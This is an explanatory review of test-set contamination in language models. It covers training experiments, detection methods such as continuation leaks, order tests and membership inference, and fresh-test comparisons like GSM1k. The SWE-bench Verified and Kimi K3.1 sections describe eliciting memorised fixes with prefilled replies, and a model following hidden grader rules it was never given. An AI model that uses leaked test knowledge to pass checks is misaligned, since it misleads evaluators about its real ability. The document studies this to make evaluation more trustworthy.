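On a multiple-choice test, a small increase in the probability of the correct option can change the model's answer. A model that has to write out a solution benefits less easily from a leak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied this with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. They kept the total at 20 training tokens per parameter, so the copies replaced other text.

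With 10 or fewer copies of the test set in their training data, the models solved almost no more problems than with none. Near 100 copies, accuracy jumped towards its maximum. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest model's. Only the largest model had room for 3,162 copies, which would fill 64% of its training data.

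Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems. In one, they reworded each problem but kept its numbers. In the other, they kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answer. Accuracy on both versions fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for models trained without any copies. The models had memorised the solutions and could not apply the methods in them, even to the same problem in different words.

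This result may not hold for larger models. A 344-million-parameter model solves almost no competition problems on its own, so it may be unable to learn a method from a worked solution, however many times it trains on that solution. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on murder mysteries, it did improve on ones it had not seen.

### Temperature and the length of a solution

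The MATH scores also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the software picks tokens that the model rates as less probable. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token. Accuracy changed little up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about 2 for models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones.

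Raising the sampling temperature disrupts recall of long memorised solutions more than short ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to each correct token in a memorised solution. At temperature 0, it reproduces the whole solution, however long. At temperature 1, it has a 1% chance at each token of leaving the memorised text, so its chance of reproducing 100 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and its chance of reproducing 400 is about 2%. Schaeffer and colleagues observed a similar pattern in their largest model with 316 copies. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% for solutions of 400.

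In practice, the probability is not constant, because each memorised token makes the next one easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss at the t-th token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, as E + A·t^(−α). The chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is then approximately

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha} - 1\right)\right)$$

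If E is clearly above zero, the model keeps a fixed risk of error at every token, and its chance of reproducing a full solution falls quickly towards zero as the solution gets longer. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the risk shrinks so quickly that the chance levels off at exp(−A/(α−1)), and the model can reproduce even very long solutions.

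The researchers call high temperature a "truth serum" because it removes the benefit of memorisation. High temperature is less useful for the multiple-choice tests in the other experiments, where the evaluator compares the probabilities of the options instead of sampling text.

Later training can remove the benefit too. Schaeffer and colleagues trained the contaminated models further on MATH's training set. This lowered the test-set loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set but raised it for models that had seen more than 10. On renumbered problems, however, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. The models apparently improved at mathematics while forgetting the test solutions, so a lower score after further training does not always mean that a model has become less capable.

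### The fitted law and "irreducible" error

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how much computation a leak is worth. They fitted the average loss on the reference solutions with the formula

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\, C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and R is the number of copies of the test set. For a given R, the second term shrinks as computation grows, at a rate set by α(R). Researchers call the first term, E(R), the irreducible error because it would remain even with infinite computation.

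The fitted E(R) fell from 3.594 with no leaked copies to 0.0347 with 316, which means the probability of a typical correct token rose from about 3% to about 97%. With one copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, the loss the fit predicts for infinite compute on clean data.

That conclusion depends on the formula holding at any scale, and there is little reason to think it does. The fit for each R estimates three parameters from at most five models, and the largest model used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. An irreducible error of 3.594 would mean that no clean model, however large, could typically give the correct token a probability above 3%. This is implausible for mathematical solutions, which contain many predictable steps and repeated expressions. The true irreducible error is probably much lower, in which case a larger clean model could reach an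 error below 3.594.

The formula also does not show that exposure changed with model size. Larger models in the experiment trained on more data, so one copy made up 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest's. This share would approach zero as models and their training data kept growing. The fit assumes that larger models' greater ability to memorise will always make up for the shrinking share, but results from five small models cannot establish that.

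One copy of the test set lowered the models' loss on the reference solutions, but the models still solved almost none of the problems, so the result is not evidence that a single copy raises a MATH score. It is good evidence that a single copy can have a detectable effect on a small model, which Schaeffer and colleagues note may conflict with earlier work on memorisation.

### Why leakage can be both potent and negligible

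These experiments appear to contradict each other, since a few copies of a benchmark can add 15 points to one model's score and nothing to another's. *The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 paper by some of the researchers behind the MATH study, explains the difference by dose, capacity and incentive. The dose is the benchmark's share of the training data. Capacity is the number of parameters, which limits how much a model can memorise. The incentive is how much memorising the benchmark lowers the training loss. That loss is an average over all the data, so memorising the benchmark lowers it more when the benchmark makes up a larger share.

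The following table shows whether this explanation fits the multiple-choice experiments. The dose is the number of copies of each question per billion training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Copies | Copies per billion tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 4 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 124 million | 37 billion | 12 | 0.3 | Not detectable |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 4 | 0.3 | 16 |
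| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 12 | 0.8 | 32 |
| 1.5 billion (OLMo-2) | 210 billion | 4 | 0.02 | About 1 |
| 1.5 billion (OLMo-2) | 210 billion | 144 | 0.7 | 19 |

Model size and the number of copies relative to the amount of training data explain much of the pattern. At 0.3 copies per billion tokens, the smallest model showed no detectable gain, while the 774-million-parameter model gained 16 points. Four copies were very few relative to OLMo-2's training data, and the gain was correspondingly small.

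Dose does not fully explain the differences in gains. At a similar dose of 0.7 or 0.8, OLMo-2 gained less than the 774-million-parameter model, although it was twice the size. OLMo-2 had trained on seven times as many tokens per parameter, so more text may have competed with the copies for the same capacity. The models' designs and the format of the questions also differed. The dose also does not account for when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues found that a model could forget or retain the same texts depending on the quarter of training in which they appeared.

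The MATH experiments also support the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on up to 16 times the Chinchilla amount of data while keeping the number of copies fixed. The extra data reduced test loss for models with few or no copies but increased it for heavily contaminated ones. The increase began at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter models and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter models. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the benefit of contamination more readily. Alternatively, the larger models may have memorised more from a single copy and so had more to lose.

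### From small models to frontier models

Bordt and colleagues argue that many recent models have trained on so much data that individual test questions probably no longer matter. The argument is most convincing for small models with long training runs, such as OLMo-7B, which trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount. Llama 3 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but it has so many parameters that this was less than twice the Chinchilla amount. By this measure, it is closer to the models in the first table, where four copies raised scores by up to 16 points, than to those that forgot everything.

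The OLMo experiments also suggest that forgetting takes longer in larger models. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget the same fraction of the gain, which matches the ratio of their parameter counts. OLMo-7B lost 87% of its gain over roughly 100 billion tokens. If the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to parameters, a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 6 trillion tokens to lose the same share, or 40% of Llama 3's training. This extrapolation is weak because it rests on two models, but it gives little reason to assume that a very large model would forget a leak from the second half of training.

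The dose in real pretraining data is also uncertain. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of their web data for the benchmark questions before inserting any. Most questions had no substantial match, and those that did usually had fewer than 10, or less than 0.1 copies per billion tokens. This is below the lightest dose in the models they trained from scratch, but a model with hundreds of times as many parameters might memorise at a lower dose. The MATH threshold is even harder to apply to larger training runs. To make up 2% of 15 trillion tokens, the test set would have to appear more than 200,000 times. A larger model would presumably need a smaller share, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

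Test questions that appear late in pretraining are a greater concern, because developers often finish with a smaller, carefully chosen dataset rich in questions and answers. One copy in a final stage of 100 billion tokens is 150 times as concentrated as one copy in 15 trillion, and the model has little training left to forget it. *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore focused its search for test questions on this stage.

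The developers also measured the effect by running the 100-billion-token stage with and without decontamination. The model trained on leaked questions scored higher on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD and on a version of MATH, but not on GSM8K, even though all of its questions had leaked. This is possibly because the model could already learn this type of problem from other data. In a shorter trial, one of the mathematics collections used in this stage had raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points. Late exposure can therefore inflate a realistic model's score, but the developers could not have predicted from the extent of the leak which scores would rise.

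Most of the experiments inserted exact copies, but real training data may contain many paraphrases of the same question. Bordt and colleagues left out paraphrases because their models were probably too small to benefit from them. They cite an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points after training on reworded test questions. However, Wei and colleagues pretrained 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on paraphrases of MMLU questions and found that the models still could not answer the originals.

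The same models did learn from paraphrased biographies and could answer questions about the people in them. After many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled details from a name alone better when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies. Paraphrases can evidently teach a model facts it can retrieve in a new context. The failure on MMLU may be due to its harder questions or to the models' limited ability.

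*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested larger models, with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters, but exposed them to the answers only after pretraining. Each of the 2,048 programming tasks came with a unique key and four possible values, and nothing in the task indicated which value was correct. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two add-on modules, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, with 64 exposures per answer. Only one of the two modules had therefore trained on the answer to any given task.

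Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25%, the level of random guessing. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tables and data fields had different names. These gains are hard to compare with those in the other studies because Singh ran the modules at only 28% to 44% of full strength.

The gains probably survived rewording because every version kept the same key, so the model only had to recall which value went with it. The reworded MATH problems had no such key. Many real benchmark questions contain a distinctive name or an unusual set of numbers, which a large model might use in the same way to recall an answer it had learned from a paraphrase.

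## Probing models whose training data is undisclosed

Outsiders who can't search the training files have to look for contamination in a model's output. The strongest evidence is a model writing out a complete test question and its answer when the prompt contained neither. Statistical tests can detect weaker signs of contamination, but those signs can also have other causes.

### Letting a base model write past its answer

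To test a base model, evaluators usually show it a few solved examples followed by a test question, and the software stops the model after it answers. If the software lets it continue, the model writes more questions and answers in the same format. These questions should be new. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported how often they were other questions from the same test set.

The researchers ran four public base models on 20 benchmarks with the stopping rules switched off. One prompt ended with problem 66 of HumanEval, the task of adding up the codes of capital letters. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, solved it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with the benchmark's own solution. It also reproduced a typo in problem 67, "examble" for "example". After a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the model wrote 15 more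 questions, 14 of which matched the test set completely.

The study counted a test example as leaked only if the model wrote, in one item, the whole question, all the answer options or the accompanying passage, and the correct answer. The comparison ignored capital letters and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For programming tasks, the generated code had to match the benchmark's reference solution, so a different program that worked did not count. The researchers excluded the question in the prompt and the solved examples. The table gives the percentage of each test set that leaked by this rule.

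| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

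The ERNIE figures for HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K are very hard to explain unless the model was trained on the tests, because it could not have guessed hundreds of questions word for word and in the right order. The WinoGrande figures have a simpler explanation. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, for example, a surgeon gets the "easier" cases in the first sentence and the "harder" ones in the second. A model given the first sentence can easily write the second without having seen it. All four models have similar rates on this benchmark, and the study does not treat those rates as evidence of a leak.

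Some of the matches on DROP, where all four models had rates of 2% to 3%, may also be accidental. DROP asks many questions about each passage, so a model prompted with the passage could generate another of its questions by chance.

### The Anti-Hack score

The study also calculated what would be left of each score without the leaked examples. Its Anti-Hack score marks every leaked example as wrong and keeps the total number of examples the same:

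$$\text{Anti-Hack score} = \frac{\text{correct answers to examples that did not leak}}{\text{all examples in the test set}}$$

ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, but it had reproduced 158 of them in separate continuation runs. Counting only the other 6 as correct lowers its score from 100% to 3.66%.

Neither figure measures ERNIE's programming ability, because a version trained without the 158 leaked problems might have solved all of them or none. That version's score could lie anywhere between the two figures, or even below 3.66% if ERNIE also trained on the remaining six problems without reproducing them. The upper part of the range is more plausible, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base solved 76% and 89% of the problems with far fewer leaks.

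The next table gives the average scores over all 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, and the bottom two models move to the top. This shows that ERNIE's lead depended on its answers to leaked questions. ERNIE may not be the weakest of the four, though, because the adjustment also removes answers that a model would have got right without having seen the questions. It also penalises accidental matches. The paired sentences in WinoGrande account for about half a point of the drop in each model's score, which is over a third of the total drop for Hy3 and DeepSeek.

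The published figures also allow a smaller estimate of the leak's effect, made by comparing scores on leaked and clean questions, as developers have done since GPT-3. On GPQA, the figures imply that ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions correctly (76%) but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored 48% to 51% on the whole test. ERNIE's reported score was 59%, so by this estimate the leak added about 9 points. Its Anti-Hack score is 26 points below the reported score.

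On OpenBookQA, ERNIE correctly answered 99% of the leaked questions and 97% of the rest. Either the leak made little difference there, or the model had also trained on the remaining questions. The comparison cannot show which is true, because a question the model did not reproduce may still have been in its training data.

The results also depend heavily on the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough checks, and its reference solutions often differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems but matched the reference solution for only 6.1%, presumably because it had learned the original solutions. Its HumanEval+ score of 84.76% falls to 78.66% under the strict rule and to 1.22% if only the question has to match.

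### Questioning models about SWE-bench Verified

The continuation method suits base models, but most people use models that have been trained further and normally stop after answering. Investigators can instead prompt these models directly for any test material they have memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes such an audit.

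SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix, which hidden tests then check. The original fixes are public, as are the projects' later versions and release notes.

OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the ID, bug report, original fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, and could change the instructions, the questions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the problem the reply contained. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in the strongest cases, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

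Those examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini received only a problem's identification number. It produced the content of the bug report and the repair, a change to the pattern that decides which usernames are valid, with the correct line numbers.
- Claude named the file and function that a repair had changed, and quoted the deleted lines together with the comment above them.
- GPT-5.2 received most of the bug report's title, which asked the software not to query a database when the username is missing. It wrote the condition that the real repair had added.

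The Gemini example is the strongest, since the model could hardly have worked out a repair from a number. The GPT-5 example is weaker because the question had mentioned what the repair stopped the software from doing. Claude had evidently memorised part of the project, but the lines it quoted were already in the public code before the repair, so they are weaker evidence that it had trained on the repair.

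OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact original repair, but the model put the new condition in the wrong place. The original repair checks the condition after looking for the username under an alternative name. GPT-5.2's version stops before that lookup, which would block some valid logins. A good programmer might have guessed the condition from the title alone.

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. The post gives examples but no contamination rate, so readers cannot tell whether a model remembered five of the 500 problems or 400. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to solve problems they had trained on, but gives no figures. It did not report asking the same questions about repairs made after a model's training cutoff, which would have indicated how often a capable model can guess such details.

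### Flawed tests, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the score

The audit also found flaws in the hidden tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function with a particular name that the bug report did not mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the report did not specify. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

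These percentages apply to the problems that were hardest for o3 and amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Flawed tests can require details that the bug report omits. This lowers the score of a model that has to rely on the report, but contamination can supply those details. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", which the bug report did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included a guess that the option was introduced in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. The model could have learned this from the project's release notes, even if its training data contained no copy of the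 benchmark.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases and no complete repair.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1

A model can also reveal exposure while working on a task, without being prompted to recall benchmark data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research, who tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model treated a rule from the hidden tests as one of its instructions, although the task had not mentioned it. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the original.

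*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and an automatic judge. When the models solved tasks normally, K3.1's output contained a possible hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3's did on 1. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 and 6 of 66 for K3.

In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1 listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so one such match could be an informed guess. The results for K3 suggest how often guesses and judging errors occur, unless K3 also trained on some of the tests. Such guesses and errors are too rare to explain the 34 tasks for K3.1.

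The study links this behaviour to post-training, but the output alone cannot establish when the model learned the rules.

### A preference for the published order

Statistical tests can detect exposure even when a model reproduces none of the benchmark's text. One test relies on the order in which the questions were published, which is usually arbitrary. A model that trained on the published file may have learned that order along with the questions.

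Suppose a file contains 500 questions. The tester joins them in the published order and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. The tester then does the same for 999 random orders. If the model never trained on the file, and the published order is as arbitrary as the others, each of the 1,000 orders has the same chance of coming first. The published order would come first by luck only once in 1,000 tests. In general, if b of m random orders score at least as high as the published one, the probability of so good a result by chance is at most

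$$p = \frac{1+b}{m+1}$$

With b = 0 and m = 999, p is 0.001. The test has the advantage of needing no clean model and no second set of questions. The questions are the same in every order, so their difficulty cannot affect the result.

The test requires the published order to be arbitrary. If the creators grouped the questions by subject, each question would make the next one easier to predict, and even a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark would assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A comparison model helps to rule this out, as BLIP-2 did in the medical image study by Xu, Wu and Ryu.

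A positive result shows that the questions were in the training data in their published order, but not that they raised the score. The test misses a leak if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if the model learned them from separate web pages. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Methods of this type also work on individual questions. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) compared several in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, using models they had trained further on test questions, so they knew which questions had leaked. Some methods rearranged the material, while others looked for short matching word sequences. Matching word sequences gave the best balance between missed leaks and false alarms, and one of the rearrangement methods came close. However, Hidayat and colleagues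 trained their models on the questions after ordinary pretraining. A leak from early in a long pretraining run would probably be harder to find, since models forget much of what they trained on early.

### Unusually low loss

A simpler test compares how well the model predicts the text of benchmark questions and of newly written questions on the same topic. For each question, the tester averages the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives each token of a benchmark question a probability of 60%, the average loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If it gives each token of a new question a probability of 20%, the average loss is about 1.61. A large gap across many questions suggests that the model was trained on the benchmark.

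The gap could also come from the wording. A question that quotes a famous speech has a low loss in any competent model, because the speech appears on many web pages. Short answers and stock phrases have the same effect. The new questions may also mention rarer names or more recent events.

In forecasting, Li and colleagues make the same objection about smooth seasonal series. A model that was never trained on a particular town's temperatures can still predict that July will be warmer than January. Its error will be low because the series is easy to predict, so a fixed error threshold would flag it as contaminated.

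### Membership inference on single examples

Membership inference uses signals such as loss to judge whether a particular example was in the training data. On large language models, it often does little better than guessing. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing earlier studies, that the method's advantage over chance disappears as training datasets grow.

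The main difficulty is that one exposure among billions of examples changes the loss very little, while examples differ from one another a great deal. Suppose that training on a question lowers its loss by δ on average, and that losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in both groups. The chance that a random training question has a lower loss than a random new one is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

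where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. If δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.5, the AUC is 0.53. The effect is real, but it gives almost no information about any one question.

Averaging over many questions makes the same effect visible. With 1,000 questions in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

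$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The difference of 0.05 is more than twice that, and would arise by chance only about once in 80 tests. Dataset inference uses this reasoning to test whether a whole dataset was in the training data.

Averaging also magnifies any other difference between the groups. If the comparison questions are slightly harder and their loss is 0.05 higher for that reason alone, the calculation gives the same result for a clean model as for a contaminated one. Measuring how often a method raises false alarms requires questions that resemble the benchmark but that the model certainly never trained on. When the training data is undisclosed, researchers usually use material written after the training cutoff, but newer texts have different topics and vocabulary, so a method can appear to detect training data when it only distinguishes old texts from new ones.

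The boundary between the groups is also unclear, because a question that never appeared verbatim in the training data may have appeared in paraphrase.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when someone checks a whole leaderboard. Checking 50 uncontaminated models on 20 benchmarks takes 1,000 tests, and a method that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce about 10 false alarms.

### Dataset inference for tabular models

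Wahdany and colleagues developed a method for judging whether a tabular model was trained on a particular table. The investigator alters the table given to the model and observes how the predictions change.

One of the 20 alterations removes the completed rows, so the model has to predict without any examples from the table. If it still does better than chance, it may have learned the table in pretraining. Another alteration adds copies of the test rows with wrong answers. A model that relies only on its input will probably repeat the wrong answers, but one that has learned the table may not. Because no single measurement reliably distinguished training tables from others, Wahdany and colleagues measured up to 14 properties of the output under each alteration and combined the results into 678 numbers per table.

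They tested two situations. An outside auditor knows only some tables that were not in the training data, and looks for tables on which the model behaves unusually by comparison. An inside auditor also knows many of the training tables and can train a classifier to distinguish the two groups.

To check for false alarms, they repeated each test on TabPFN-2.5, which had trained on none of the tables. Any success on this "blind" model must come from differences between the two groups of tables. The table below gives the AUC for each case, obtained with the inside auditor's TabPFN-2.5 classifier.

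| Model | Outside auditor | Blind check | Inside auditor | Blind check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.652 | 0.442 | 0.994 | 0.689 |
| TabDPT | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.695 | 0.611 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.560 |

The inside auditor separated the two groups almost perfectly for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, an SAP model trained on about 2.2 million real tables. But anyone with a complete list of the training tables can just look for the benchmark in it. Wahdany and colleagues designed the inside test mainly for companies that want to measure how much private information their model might reveal. The outside figure of 0.652 is the relevant one for checking someone else's leaderboard entry, and it is too low to support an accusation about a typical table. Some training tables did stand out clearly, however.

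In the blind check, the groups could be told apart from TabPFN-2.5's behaviour with a score of 0.689, well above chance, although the model had trained on none of these tables. Without this check, a researcher could have mistaken the difference for evidence of training. Subtracting the blind result is only a rough correction, since the model under test may react more strongly than TabPFN-2.5 to the same differences.

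The researchers then varied the training of nanoTabPFN, a small model originally trained on artificial tables. Training it on real tables instead raised the AUC to 0.92. Enlarging the model from 3.7 million to 115.8 million parameters had no such effect. Cutting the number of artificial tables to 100, so that each was repeated far more often during training, raised the AUC to 0.72.

The signal does not always depend on individual rows. Wahdany and colleagues also made artificial tables that kept the distribution of values in each column of a real table and the correlations between pairs of columns, and training on these left detectable traces too. A positive result may therefore mean that the model learned a table's general statistics, which would not necessarily help it recall the answers to test rows.

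### TSFMAudit for forecasting models

For forecasting models, *TSFMAudit* measures how a model changes when it trains further on the suspect dataset. Li and colleagues expected a model that had already learned a dataset to improve quickly with only small changes to its parameters. They trained each model for ten more rounds and calculated

$$a_t = \frac{(\ell_0 - \ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t}$$

where ℓ_0 is the loss at the start, ℓ_t the loss after round t, and w_t the distance that the parameters have moved. Suppose the loss falls by 30% on two datasets, but the parameters move by 2 units on the first and 6 on the second. The efficiencies are 0.15 and 0.05, which makes the first dataset more suspicious.

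An easy dataset would also allow quick improvement, so Li and colleagues ran the same procedure on four reference methods that had never trained on time series. These included two small untrained networks and a model trained on photographs. A classifier then compared the suspect model with the references. The researchers set the threshold for flagging a dataset high enough that none of the calibration datasets they had labelled as clean were flagged.

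*TSFMAudit* tests six models on 137 datasets. The next table compares its method with the loss before any further training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of contaminated datasets that a method flags and the share of clean ones it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. The second measure is the correlation between verdicts and labels, where guessing gives 0 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with labels |
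|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.528 | 0.044 |
| *TSFMAudit* | 0.603 | 0.125 |

*TSFMAudit* is better than loss alone, but both are weak. Dividing the model's loss by a reference method's loss, an idea from membership inference, did not help either, and the resulting ratio's correlations with the labels ranged from −0.031 to 0.012.

The labels are uncertain. A model is labeled "contaminated" if its developer documented training it on the dataset and "clean" if the developer did not, so some apparent false alarms could be correct. A "contaminated" label could also be wrong. For example, Li and colleagues label daily solar data as part of TiRex's training, but Meyer and colleagues report that TiRex's developers left the solar data out as a precaution. The "contaminated" label also covers models that trained only on the earlier part of a dataset.

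For a more reliable set of clean examples, Li and colleagues used 50 datasets from TIME, a benchmark released after the six models. *TSFMAudit* correctly classified 97.33% of the 300 model-dataset pairs as clean, with eight false positives. That false-positive rate is low, but a method that labeled every dataset clean would have scored 100%. If *TSFMAudit* correctly classified clean datasets at the same rate in the main experiment, its balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that it flagged only about 23% of the contaminated ones.

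### When a test finds nothing

A test failed to detect training data in Real-TabPFN-2.5. Its developers disclosed that they had trained it on 43 real tables, yet Wahdany and colleagues could not distinguish the training tables they tested from others any better than in the blind check. They think the model probably retained little about those tables. That may be reassuring for a leaderboard, because a model gains no advantage from tables it has retained nothing about. But anyone who took the result as evidence that the tables were absent from training would have been wrong.

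As *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* states, a model's failure to reproduce a test does not prove that its training data is clean either. ERNIE reproduced no complete example from MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, but wrote out the full question for 2% of them. The cap on output length also limited what the study could find. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens after a GPQA question but only 256 after an MMLU question, which leaves little room for long questions. A developer could also train a model to stop after its answer, and the method would then find nothing even if the test had leaked.

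Leaked questions can probably inflate a model's score even if the model cannot reproduce them word for word. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a few copies of a multiple-choice question were enough to raise accuracy, and a method that looks for whole questions could miss such a leak. Researchers could measure how often these methods miss leaks by running them on Olmo 3 and Soofi S, because people have already found leaked tests in both models' public training data.

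## Comparing old tests with new or altered ones

Evaluators can also check a score by giving the model new questions that are similar to the old ones and equally difficult. A score that reflects ability should stay about the same, so a drop suggests that the model memorised the old questions. Anyone who can query a model can run this comparison, and the result is in the same units as the leaderboard.

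The gap between the two scores can have several causes:

$$S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}} = I + T + D + \varepsilon$$

The gap between a model's scores on the old and new questions is the sum I + T + D + ε. I is the inflation from test questions in the training data, T is the gain from tuning towards the benchmark that does not carry over to the new questions, D is the effect of the new questions being harder, and ε is chance. The evaluator sees only the total, so the gap measures inflation only if the other three terms are close to zero.

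### GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K

Most later comparisons of this kind follow the design of GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI hired people to write new problems for it in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many. The writers used no language models. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

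Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, and large numbers are harder for language models, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the two sets comparable, leaving 1,205.

Zhang and colleagues tested in three ways whether the sets were equally difficult:

- They showed 19 annotators groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. The annotators picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
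- They gave 14 annotators 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k.
- They ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets.

These checks would have revealed only a large difference in difficulty. If a separate group of 14 people solved each set, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, so the new problems could take people about a tenth longer without the test detecting it. The two old models are also weak at arithmetic and solve few problems from either set, so their scores on the two sets could not differ much.

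The models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

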